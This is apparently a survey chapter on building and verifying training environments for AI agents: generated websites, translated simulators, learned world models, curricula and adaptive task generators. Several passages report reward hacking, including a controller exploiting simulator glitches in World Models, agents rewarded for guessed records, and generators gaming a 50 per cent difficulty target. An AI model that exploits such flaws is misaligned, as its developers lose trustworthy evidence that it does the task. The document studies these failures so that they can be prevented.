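A grader that accepts everything would pass all of these checks, so developers also need to test it on attempts that should fail. In Mei Davis's case, the developer can run an agent that does nothing, one that exchanges the pet bed instead, and one that doesn't process the return but tells her it's done. The grader should reject all three. The agent that does nothing is especially useful because it exposes tasks whose goal was already met at the start.

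### Websites checked and repaired before training

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checks lead to better agents. They had a language model generate 500 websites for six kinds of organisation, including shops, banks and hospitals. The average site had 12.4 defects, and only 48.6 per cent of the tasks were possible to complete.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed what the page displayed but put nothing in the cart, and the link to the cart led nowhere. The grader checked whether an order had been marked as placed, but no button on the site could do that.

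The method finds and repairs defects before training starts. Ordinary programs check for dead links, missing database fields and similar faults. Four GPT-4 verifiers, each specialising in one area, check for problems that need more judgement, such as prices that differ between pages. When one finds a defect, it alerts the others whose areas might be affected. The system first repairs the defects that hold up others, then checks the affected pages again. This process is meant to continue until no critical defect remains and the system has found a working sequence of actions for every task.

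This took 18 minutes per site and raised the share of tasks that were possible to 94.8 per cent. Because the system was optimising for its own check, Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate program to search for solutions, which put the share at 92.9 per cent. They also replayed 240 tasks themselves and judged 91.7 per cent of them possible.

The finished sites run partly on code and partly on a language model. Fixed rules handle ordinary actions like scrolling and following links. When the agent does something that changes the records, such as placing an order, a language model proposes the change, and a program accepts it only if the altered fields are permitted and the database stays consistent. This design ran nearly nine times as many attempts per hour as having a model simulate every step, and reproduced the correct records almost as often (96.3 per cent against 97.1). Without the program's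 check, the figure fell to 88.2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a very small agent, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on three outside benchmarks. WebArena has realistic copies of websites, WebShop is a simulated shop, and MiniWoB++ consists of short browser exercises. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| Training websites | WebArena-compatible tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
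|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Verified, reward only for finishing | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Verified, reward also for progress | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

The full method beat training on unverified sites by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points, but it combines the repairs with rewards for partial progress, such as putting the right mouse in the cart. With a reward only for finishing, the gains from verified sites were 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena is well within the margin of error, so verification alone may not have helped there. The gains on the other two benchmarks are more convincing, and Zhang and colleagues point out that those benchmarks look more like the training sites.

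Deleting the impossible tasks would take less work than repairing the websites. About 3,300 of the original 6,842 tasks were possible before any repairs, but none of the agents in the study trained on only those. We therefore don't know how much of the benefit came from repairing websites and how much came from no longer penalizing the agent for failing impossible tasks.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues put defects back into verified sites and trained new agents. Faults that made tasks impossible, such as missing submit buttons, did the most damage. They were less common than faults like placeholder text, many of which did little harm. For a builder with limited time, counting blocked tasks is therefore more useful than counting defects.

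The 180 WebArena tasks were a subset that agents could attempt using only the text and structure of the page, and even the best agent failed more than four fifths of them. Verification also compares each website mainly with itself and with the verifiers' general knowledge. It can show that a product has the same price on every page, but not that a real bank handles a disputed payment the way the generated bank website does.

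### Translating an environment that already exists

A coding agent's work is easier to check when it rewrites an existing environment, because the new version can be compared with the original. Researchers usually rewrite environments to make them run faster. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, note that running the environment typically takes 50 to 90 per cent of training time. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite environments in faster languages or to run on graphics processors, including a Game Boy emulator, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah and the Pokémon battle simulator Showdown.

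Their standard is that, given the same random seed and the same actions, both versions should produce the same observations, rewards and endings at every step. For physics, they allow tiny numerical differences. Nobody can test every possible sequence of actions, so they test in four stages:

1. The coding agent translates one component at a time and tests it alone.
2. It tests how the components work together.
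3. It runs 100 full episodes in both versions with the same seeds and actions, and compares every step.
4. The researchers train agents in each version and test them in the other.

When a test fails, the coding agent repairs the code and tries again. The small component tests at the start were essential for HalfCheetah. Using only full episodes, the coding agent made 42 attempts without getting the physics right. The episodes showed that the robot's movements were wrong, but not that one force had the wrong sign. When the component tests were added, the agent succeeded in five attempts.

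The Pokémon simulator gained the most speed. Training ran at 681 steps per second in the original and about 15 million in the translation, mostly because the translation runs thousands of battles at once on a graphics processor. Karten and colleagues estimate that the translation cost $6, extrapolating from 5 of its roughly 30 modules. Environments that engineers had already optimised gained much less. The new HalfCheetah, for example, was about as fast as Google's version.

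Karten and colleagues report that all five environments passed the final stage. The Pokémon result is convincing, since agents won equally often in both versions. The HalfCheetah result is doubtful. Agents trained in the translation averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference version, and the difference of 107 exceeds the margin of 100 the researchers had set for calling the two versions equivalent.

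Even a test that finds no errors covers only the situations that the test agents reached. Karten and colleagues recommend repeating the last stage as agents improve, because a stronger agent may reach states that earlier agents didn't. For the refund shop, a builder with access to the company's order software could do something similar by running the same returns through both systems, then adding the unusual cases that a better agent discovers.

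An accurate translation also keeps any mistakes in the original. One of the five environments was a Pokémon card game with no existing simulator, so the researchers first collected the rules from websites and built a slow version from them. An early attempt used the rules of a different card game, but the component tests and a check of the rules caught the mistake. If it had reached the slow version, the fast one could have matched that version at every step while teaching agents the wrong game.

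## Using a trained model as the environment

Rewriting an environment in code requires the original program or a clear statement of its rules. A developer training an agent to use a hospital's private booking system may have neither, and nobody can write out everything that might happen on a busy street. A learned simulator instead uses a trained model to predict how the real environment would respond.

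In the refund shop, the model would write the refund tool's reply, and the agent would choose its next action as if the reply were real. Scoring and training then work as in any other environment. The simulator's part is to compute

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f(c,\; o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t)$$

where $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted observation, the $o$'s and $a$'s are the observations and actions so far, and $c$ is a text that describes the tools, the rules and the starting state.

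A language model acting as the environment usually has no database. In the setup that *OccuBench* (2026) formalises, the environment's state exists only in the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. The description can include a rule that the remaining stock falls after each booking, but no program enforces it.

### Language models that imitate tools and screens

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, which uses a reasoning model to simulate the environment. In one example, an airline's AI agent looks up a passenger named Nina Cho. The simulating model has no record of her, so it reasons that a plausible record will do and invents an address, a date of birth and a credit card.

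Li, Inan and colleagues used simulation in two ways. First, GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini wrote complete recordings of imaginary episodes, and small open models learned to imitate them. Then o4-mini served as a live environment for reinforcement learning and judged whether each attempt succeeded. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on OfficeBench, which tests work across several office applications, and on τ²-bench. They trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark.

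| Training | OfficeBench, two applications | OfficeBench, three applications | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Imitating simulated recordings | 57.8 | 27.3 | 40.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 | 42.8 |
| Or reinforcement learning in the real OfficeBench | 60.8 | 28.6 | not compared |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The recordings also drew on real environments, because the pipeline expanded about 5,000 existing episodes into 90,000 for τ²-bench and 76 into 30,000 for OfficeBench.

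Surprisingly, training in the simulator worked better than training in the real OfficeBench. Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more useful feedback. The real software returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini's message gave the reason, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. But a programmer could add the same explanation to the code. Agent World Model compared coded tools with GPT-5's imitation of the same tools, and the coded ones gave better results on all three outside benchmarks.

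A language model can also imitate screens. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to represent websites and phone apps as structured lists of headings, buttons and text. If an agent searches a shop for sneakers, the model first predicts that a page of results will appear, then drafts the page's contents and gives each element a position. Ordinary rules, rather than the model, handle scrolling. A teacher agent explores these screens without instructions, and the pipeline then writes an instruction that fits what the teacher did. A student agent learns by imitating the teacher.

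This training raised a small Llama model's success rate on WebArena's 812 tasks from 2.3 to 6.3 per cent. On AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, a small Qwen model rose from 0 to 8.6 per cent. The same pipeline produced lower scores when the teacher explored the real test environments: 4.3 per cent on WebArena and 4.7 on AndroidWorld. Searches there often found nothing, many account pages required a login, and the few available accounts had similar settings. The simulator had none of these obstacles, which helps when collecting recordings, but an agent that will meet failed searches in its work also needs to practise on them. All the scores are low (GPT-4o managed 13.1 per cent on WebArena without this training), so they are weak evidence of how simulated practice would help a capable agent.

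### A simulator trained for the job

GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini are general models instructed to act as an environment. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) instead trained models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web searches and phones, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The team compared the models' predicted replies with real ones, and a judging model scored each prediction for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, against 54.7 for the same model without this training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. Web search was the hardest to imitate, with a best score of 37.8.

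The team then used the larger simulator to train a smaller agent on 4,000 simulated tasks for personal assistants like OpenClaw. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on an outside benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on the team's own benchmark, QwenClawBench. Training with Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator produced almost no gain, with scores of 66.7 and 47.8. Qwen3.6-Plus was moderately less faithful than the larger simulator, having scored 50.8 on the comparison with real replies.

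Developers can also make a learned simulator more difficult by describing the difficulty in a prompt. In one prompt, the team specified a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large download should finish but the installation should fail. For search agents, the simulator can return partial results so that the agent has to keep looking. Agents trained this way scored 50.3 per cent, while agents trained with a live search engine scored 45.6 per cent. The team attributes the advantage to this control over the simulator. A developer could test how much of the advantage depends on simulation by training agents on a live search engine with a filter that withholds some results.

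The simulator can invent a consistent fictional world in which the agent has to look things up. In the real world, an agent can sometimes answer from memory and get credit for a search it never made. The Qwen Team reports that agents trained in fictional worlds improved at real searches, though these are the developer's own figures. Without a detailed starting state, the simulator's replies become less faithful and the agent gains less.

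### Practising in imagined images

Game characters and robots often choose actions based on images, and predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation. A latent world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. *DreamTest* (2026) explains the design used in Dreamer, a well-known series of these systems. During training, one part of the model computes the latent state from a real observation, while another learns to predict that state without using the observation. To create imagined episodes, the system runs only the second part, which predicts one latent state after another. The model also predicts the reward and when the episode ends.

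Minecraft has been a common test because collecting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires completing many tasks in the right order. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. Dreamer needed up to 100 million steps in the real game.

The fourth version, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned from recorded play and practised only inside its own model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training, and it substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. Practice inside the model also made it better than agents that only copied the recordings. Minecraft is easy to run, so the method would be more valuable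 for robots, whose practice in the real world is slow and breaks things.

### Small errors accumulate

A simulator's reply becomes part of the history from which it predicts the next one. If each reply is correct with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the probability that all $n$ replies in an episode are correct is

$$p^n$$

A simulator that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step completes a 20-step episode without error 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, the figure is 82 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of a flawless episode requires about 99.5 per cent accuracy per step.

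Errors are unlikely to be independent, since one can cause others. If the simulator fails to record a refund in the third turn, it may show the wrong balance in the fourth and allow a second refund in the ninth. Errors may also be concentrated in a few difficult tools, in which case more episodes will be flawless than the formula predicts. Some errors matter more than others. A misspelt street name may do no harm, while a wrong delivery date can reverse the correct decision about a return.

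*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) measured one way a simulator's own output weakens its memory. An agent left a room and later came back, and the simulator had to predict what the room looked like. Some simulators did this well when given a history of real images. When the history contained their own predictions, the two designs whose lower layers mainly attend to recent context lost almost all their ability to retrieve what they had seen earlier. Testing a simulator one step at a time, with a correct history, would not have revealed this.

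### Agents learn to exploit the errors

An agent in training learns to do whatever scores well, including exploiting mistakes in the simulator. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) demonstrated this early on with a game in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room and the agent scores by staying alive. An episode lasts at most 2,100 time steps, and the task is considered solved if the agent survives for more than 750 on average.

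"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a system with three parts. One network compressed each image, a second predicted the next compressed image, and a very small controller chose the actions. The controller trained entirely in the second network's simulation of the game. It learned movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. It could survive almost to the end of a simulated episode, but in the real game it did about as badly as an agent that moved at random.

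The controller received the prediction network's internal memory as well as the compressed image. This gave it unusually good information about how the simulator worked, which probably helped it find these tricks.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulator less predictable. The second network assigns probabilities to a range of possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulator samples from that range. At a low temperature, the imagined game behaves almost the same way each time, so a trick that works once will keep working. Raising the temperature made the tricks unreliable, and the resulting controller passed the 750-step mark in the real game. Too much randomness, though, makes the imagined game too hard to learn from.

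This works for much the same reason as domain randomisation, which is that randomness can stop an agent from relying on a fluke. It also has a similar limit, since randomness can't supply a rule that the simulator never learned.

A language model that invents missing facts may be open to a similar exploit. Simia's simulator made up a record for Nina Cho, and it might do the same for a customer number that the agent guessed. Because the same model also judges the attempt, it might well mark the task as completed, and the agent could then learn that guessing works.

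### Correct replies with wrong records

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately language models simulate a single tool call. It took 400 calls from 167 environments that the *EnvScaler* pipeline had written as code, and ran each one to get the true reply and the state of the records afterwards. Each model was given the tool's code, the call and the complete records as they stood before the call, and had to predict the reply and list every change to the records. This is easier than most simulation, where the model has to reconstruct the current records from the conversation and may never see any code.

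The test covered three American models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and four Chinese ones (GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2). The models got the resulting records right 99 to 100 per cent of the time when a call should change nothing, such as a lookup or a rejected request, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time when it should change something.

The table shows the range across the seven models, by the number of changes the call should make. The last column comes from a second set of 1,300 calls, 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12.

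| Changes the call should make | Calls in the main test | Resulting records correct, main test | Resulting records correct, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 1–9% on average |

Liu, Hui and colleagues call this the state-change cliff, although accuracy doesn't fall steadily. Some calls with many changes are easy because the changes follow one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, while a call that changes five unrelated fields is harder. A return in the refund shop might also be hard if it updates the order, the stock and the payment history.

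Models often failed to create a new record, such as a log entry, that the call should have added. They also relied on common sense instead of the code. In one case, the tool accepted three wildlife sightings, but three models rejected them for having invalid latitudes, one of which was 38.75. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that a task was already complete when the records it was given listed the task as "in progress".

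Many of these errors can't be seen in the reply. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 90 per cent of the time but got the records right only 2 per cent of the time. Liu, Hui and colleagues report that for four of the models, 50 to 64 per cent of failures on calls with three or more changes came with a correct reply. Their detailed tables imply a higher share, roughly 60 to 80 per cent. The published range fits better as a share of all calls with three or more changes, rather than of failed calls alone.

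In the refund shop, such a simulator would return the message "refund issued" without recording the refund. A grader that compares the final records would then penalise an agent that had done everything correctly, while one that checks only the messages would miss the error. The error might surface later, when the agent looks up the order again.

### How far to trust the 10 to 23 per cent

The test counts a prediction as correct only if every field matches exactly, but some values cannot be known before the code runs. For example, one call verifies a login code and records the time from the computer's clock. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that should change but gave a time 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. In the six models for which the paper gives figures, such values appear in 23 to 28 per cent of the failures with three or more changes, so they do not explain the remaining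 three quarters or so.

Exact matching distorts the scores for replies even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the records right every time but matched only 15 per cent of the replies to rejected calls, because it often wrote the right message without the structured wrapper. A program could correct this. Liu, Hui and colleagues point out that such errors may even be safer, because a monitoring program can detect them.

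The models also ran with their reasoning modes switched off. With reasoning on, they got 19 to 25 per cent of the state-changing calls right. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10 to 19 per cent, but the best result hardly changed.

In the main test, the groups with the most changes are so small that a single call can shift a score by 17 to 25 percentage points. The second set has enough calls to make the general decline convincing. However, the main test's environments all come from one pipeline, and a simulator would have to reproduce that pipeline's bugs to get full marks.

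Training helped somewhat. The same researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples, and it got the records right on 45.3 per cent of the 400 calls, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best large model. It led by up to 10 points on calls with one to four changes but was nearly as poor as the others on calls with five or six. They also used it in the *EnvScaler* pipeline, where 204 environments passed the quality check instead of 191. They acknowledge that this check is partly circular because it resembles the data they trained the model on.

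One possible explanation for Simia's gains, despite these results, is that an agent can learn useful habits, such as checking a policy before acting, even if the details it sees are wrong. The small models in that study had many of these habits still to learn. An agent that already has them needs to see accurate consequences of its actions to improve further, and those are what the simulators most often got wrong.

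### When a learned simulator is the better choice

Code is the better choice for the refund shop's database, because a program won't lose the record of a refund. But no practical set of rules covers everything a customer might say, so a language model is better suited to playing the customers, as one does in τ-bench.

A learned simulator makes sense when developers can't run or copy the real system but have records of how it behaved. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) presents a method for this called Trace2Env. The simulating model uses a reference built from past interactions and records what has changed during the current episode. Across nine environments, its replies were closer to the real ones than those of a model given only a prompt. Actions that agents chose in the simulation also remained valid more often when the researchers replayed them in the real environment.

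A trained model can also be useful when real actions are irreversible, or when the conditions an agent should practise on are too rare or too varied to program one by one. It suits tasks that mostly involve reading better than tasks that update many records, and short episodes give errors less time to accumulate. In physical settings, a model trained on video can represent things that nobody knows how to write as rules, but developers still have to confirm the agent's learned behaviour on the real robot.

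Developers can use the model for only part of the environment. They can keep the records in a database, let the model propose each change, and have a program reject changes that break the rules. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran their generated websites this way, and the records were correct more often with the program's check than without it. Such a check can't catch a wrong change that the rules allow, such as a refund for the wrong item on the same order.

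## How worlds that adapt to the agent drift from reality

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even in a simulator that responds accurately to every action, because situations may come up in different proportions than in real use. A curriculum, a rule that changes the levels or tasks an agent trains on as it learns, alters these proportions on purpose. For instance, a curriculum that favours high regret keeps selecting situations the agent handles badly, even if they rarely occur in real use.

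Jiang and colleagues named the resulting mismatch *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Their example is a self-driving car that trains on icy roads. Ice is difficult, so it deserves extra practice, but a car that trains on it too often may learn to drive as if every road were icy and go too slowly in fine weather.

### The icy road in numbers

Suppose the car can't see ice and has to choose between driving fast and driving slowly. To invent some payoffs, fast driving earns 10 on a dry road and −50 on ice, while slow driving earns 6 on either. If 5 per cent of real roads are icy, fast driving earns an average of

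$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-50) = 7$$

so the car should drive fast. If a curriculum makes half of the training roads icy, fast driving earns an average of −20 in training, and the car learns to drive slowly. On real roads it then earns 6 when it could have earned 7. A much smaller shift would have had the same effect, because slow driving becomes the better choice once more than one road in fifteen (6.7 per cent) is icy.

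Now add a road sign that warns of ice on 80 per cent of icy roads and, by mistake, on 10 per cent of dry ones. The car can use the sign to update its estimate of the risk:

| Sign | Chance of ice, real roads | Fast driving earns, real roads | Chance of ice, curriculum | Fast driving earns, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.2% | 9.3 | 18% | −0.9 |
| Warning | 30% | −7.8 | 89% | −43.3 |

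On real roads, the car should drive fast unless the sign warns it, which earns about 8.9 on average. The car from the curriculum drives slowly whatever the sign shows, which still earns 6 in every case. It now falls further short of the best average than it did without the sign, because it ignores useful information.

The sign also allows training to include more icy roads before the car learns the wrong behaviour. On roads without a warning, driving fast remains the better choice in training until about 24 per cent of all training roads are icy, compared with 6.7 per cent with no signs at all. Too little ice is also harmful. If fewer than about 0.9 per cent of training roads were icy, most warnings would be false alarms, and the car would do best in training by driving fast past them.

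### When a changed frequency does harm

With a perfect sign, the curriculum could use any mixture of icy and dry roads. The car would learn to drive slowly after a warning and fast otherwise, which is right at every frequency. Jiang and colleagues' general condition follows from Bayes's rule. Let $\theta$ be the setting (here, icy or dry) and $\tau$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far. The probability of a setting given that history is

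$$P(\theta \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\theta)\,L(\tau \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,L(\tau \mid \theta')}$$

where $L(\tau \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the history in that setting. If the simulator is accurate, $L$ is the same in training as in reality, so the curriculum changes only $P(\theta)$. The best action is the one with the highest expected score,

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \tau)\,V(a \mid \tau, \theta)$$

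where $V$ is what action $a$ leads to in a known setting.

If the history leaves only one possible setting, $\theta^*$, then $L$ is zero for all the others. The fraction becomes $P(\theta^*)L(\tau \mid \theta^*)$ divided by itself, which equals 1 however common the setting was in training, so the best action doesn't depend on how common it was either. So, provided training covers every real case, a shift can do harm only where the agent has to act without knowing the fact in question.

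Even then, it doesn't always do harm, since raising the share of icy roads from 5 to 6 per cent would change nothing. The condition also describes the best possible behaviour, but a real agent with limited training may perform badly in cases it seldom sees. Jiang and colleagues count a fact as hidden if it is impossible to observe or impractical to find out.

A builder can use this to decide which of an environment's free parameters a curriculum can vary freely. In the refund shop, these include the delivery date and the payment method, which the agent can look up, but not the share of false lost-parcel claims if no log shows which claims are false.

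### Restoring the real odds

The simplest remedy is to draw hidden facts at their real frequencies instead of letting the curriculum control them. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding and tested it in a game where the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct on 70 per cent of levels and the banana on the rest. When chosen correctly, the apple gives a reward of 3 and the banana gives 10. Always choosing the banana therefore gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

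Prioritised level replay, which returns to levels where the agent seems to have most left to learn, kept swinging between levels that favoured one fruit and levels that favoured the other, and the agent never settled on the banana. With randomly drawn levels, each fruit was correct at its real frequency, but the agent struggled to get through the rooms. When replay controlled the rooms and each fruit was still correct at its real frequency, the agent learned to reach the last room and choose the banana.

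This remedy has a cost when the hidden fact affects more than the final reward. A car that meets ice at its real frequency gets little practice at driving on it. SAMPLR, short for sample-matched prioritised level replay, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the car learns from them:

1. The replay algorithm picks a track, perhaps one with a lot of ice.
2. The car drives along it. At each step, SAMPLR calculates how likely each arrangement of ice ahead would be in reality, given what has happened so far.
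3. It draws one arrangement from those odds and copies the current moment into a second simulator, with the car in the same position but with the new ice.
4. It applies the car's action in the copy. The reward and next state from the copy are the ones used to train the car and to judge how much it has left to learn.
5. The drive continues on the original track, so the car still gets into situations that would be rare on real roads.

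In the invented example, the curriculum might choose an icy road where the sign gives no warning. SAMPLR would resample the road's condition with a 1.2 per cent chance of ice, so fast driving would earn an average of 9.3, as it does in reality.

The estimated chance of ice also changes as the car drives. In Jiang and colleagues' driving test, an average of 6.25 per cent of a track's tiles were icy, but some tracks had much more ice than others. If four of the first ten tiles are icy, the estimate for the remaining tiles rises to 19 per cent. The car therefore learns to expect more ice on a road where it has already skidded, but not on every road.

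They trained cars with each method in ten runs of 5 million steps each, then tested them on longer tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives the average scores.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Replay | Replay with ice at real frequencies | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
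| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

When ice was as common as it is in reality, SAMPLR did no better than the simple remedy. It did better on tracks with far more ice than usual, and Jiang and colleagues report statistically significant gains at 40 per cent ice and above. The simple remedy is therefore enough for a builder who cares only about average performance, but SAMPLR is more useful if failures in rare conditions are serious.

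The uncorrected curriculum showed the car less ice than random levels did, the opposite of what the icy-road story would suggest. Jiang and colleagues think this is because cars can score more on tracks without ice, so regret can be higher there. Builders therefore can't assume that a curriculum over-represents difficult cases, and need to count what the agent actually trained on.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any exact state, and a builder who knows the real frequencies. The driving test met both conditions unusually well, since the second simulator was a perfect copy and the odds were exact. For the refund shop, copying the database is easy, but the figure of one false claim in fifty would have to come from records, which include only the frauds that somebody caught. Everything the customer has already written would also have to be equally believable from an honest customer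 and a liar, or the redrawn case would make no sense.

### Generators that learn alongside the agent

These remedies require somebody to list the settings and say how often each one occurs. When a language model invents the tasks, no such list exists. Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *AgentEvolver*. The agent trains on a distribution of tasks that the system generates, but its users will judge it on a different distribution, which nobody knows in advance. The hope is that improving on the first also improves the agent on the second.

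Without the target distribution, a generator needs another objective. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of methods that use the agent's success rate. The generator learns to write tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, and it adjusts as the agent improves.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one as the generator and one as the agent. The generator writes a batch of tasks, often variations on a single one, and each comes with its own means of grading, such as a reference answer or a checking program. If the agent solves a share $\hat{p}$ of the batch, the generator earns

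$$R = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2\right)$$

which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls on either side. The generator then trains on its own tasks, giving more weight to those with higher rewards, and the cycle repeats.

The agent's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Most of the gain came from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text (14.2 to 54.5), and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (7.0 to 41.8). On TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning, the score rose by only 2.3 points. In a separate comparison, GenEnv scored 12.3 per cent higher than a version whose generator wrote new tasks but never learned from the agent's results, so adapting the difficulty apparently helped.

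Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, went further and used no existing tasks at all. They started with two copies of a language model, a generator and a solver, and repeated the following loop three times:

1. The generator receives a short specification with a subject area, a type of conversation, and the number of tools and tool calls. It writes a request, a list of tools and the correct call.
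2. A program checks that the answer uses a listed tool, fills in the required fields, and takes its values from the request.
3. The solver attempts the task eight times. The generator earns the full difficulty reward if between 25 and 75 per cent of the attempts match its answer, and gradually less outside that range. It earns nothing for difficulty if none match.
4. The solver also rates how well the request, tools and answer fit together, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the generator earns more for a higher rating.
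5. After training, the generator writes 10,000 tasks. The system removes near-duplicates and tasks on which the solver's answers don't agree consistently enough with the generator's, then trains the solver on 2,000 of the rest, from easy to hard.

The main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved its average score on five tests of tool use from 24.9 to 47.8. The same model reached 43.6 to 46.1 when Acikgoz and colleagues trained it on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. People still influence the "zero data" training, because a person decides how often each kind of specification comes up.

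They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Full method | 47.8 |
| Abrupt limits on the difficulty reward | 44.1 |
| No difficulty reward | 43.5 |
| Generator that never learns | 41.7 |
| One shared model as generator and solver | 30.4 |

A generator that stayed fixed during training still produced almost three quarters of the full gain, so most of the benefit came from practising on generated tasks, and about a quarter depended on the generator adapting. Using one model as both generator and agent hurt performance most. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to conflicting goals, since the generator has to explore many possible requests and the agent has to produce precise calls.

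### What a target of 50 per cent selects

Guo and colleagues justify their target with a proof. Suppose an attempt scores $r = 1$ if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the agent passes with probability $p$. A basic reinforcement learning update is

$$g = (r - p)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where the second factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Provided that factor doesn't vary too much in size, the average squared size of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is largest at $p = 0.5$.

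A grader that ignored the agent's work and flipped a coin would pass it half the time, so the task would be ideal by this measure. The updates would be as large as possible, but they would cancel out on average because the score doesn't depend on the action, and the agent would learn nothing useful. The formula measures how much the scores vary, regardless of whether the agent or the grader caused the variation.

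The wider band in Tool-R0's difficulty reward has the same weakness. With eight attempts, a task graded by coin flip would have a pass rate between 25 and 75 per cent about 93 per cent of the time. A sound task that the solver gets right nine times in ten would fall in that range only 19 per cent of the time. A task whose grader passes everything or nothing earns little or no difficulty reward, but a task whose faulty grader produces a pass rate inside the band can earn the full reward.

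Real graders rarely score at random, but ambiguous tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a customer mentions two credit cards and asks for a refund "to my card". The generator marks the first card as correct, and the solver picks each card half the time. The right action is to ask which card the customer means, but the grader never rewards it. If the generator usually marks the first card as correct, training will teach the agent to guess the first card. Tool-R0's check on the solver's agreement should remove some of these tasks, but a strict check would also remove sound tasks that are hard for the solver.

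Hidden facts cause a related problem, which brings back the distorted frequencies of the icy road. Let $x$ be the share of lost-parcel claims that are false, and $y$ the probability that the agent pays a claim. If it can't tell the claims apart, and the grader wants it to pay honest customers and refuse liars, its success rate is

$$(1-x)\,y + x\,(1-y)$$

At $x = 0.5$, this equals one half whatever the agent does. A generator rewarded for a success rate of 50 per cent can therefore get the maximum reward by making half of the claims false, even if the real share is 2 per cent. Learning can't change the agent's success rate at that point, so the generator can keep getting the maximum reward without changing the share of false claims.

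Selecting tasks by how close the agent's success rate is to a target can also make broken tasks accumulate. Suppose 1,000 tasks start within the target band, and 50 of them have faulty graders. Once the agent has mastered 800 of the sound tasks, those fall outside the band, and the faulty tasks' share of the remaining pool rises from 5 to 25 per cent. A generator that learns from this pool may also learn to hit the target easily by writing vague requests.

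The published curves give little indication of how often this happens in practice. In GenEnv, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 14 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, and the average length of its answers grew by half. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the tasks became harder but stayed at the right level for the agent, but vaguer or more long-winded tasks could produce the same curves. An attempt also counts as valid for training if it is well formed and the checker runs without an error, even if the checker is incorrect. The scores on outside benchmarks make it unlikely that most of the tasks were broken, but a sizeable minority could have been.

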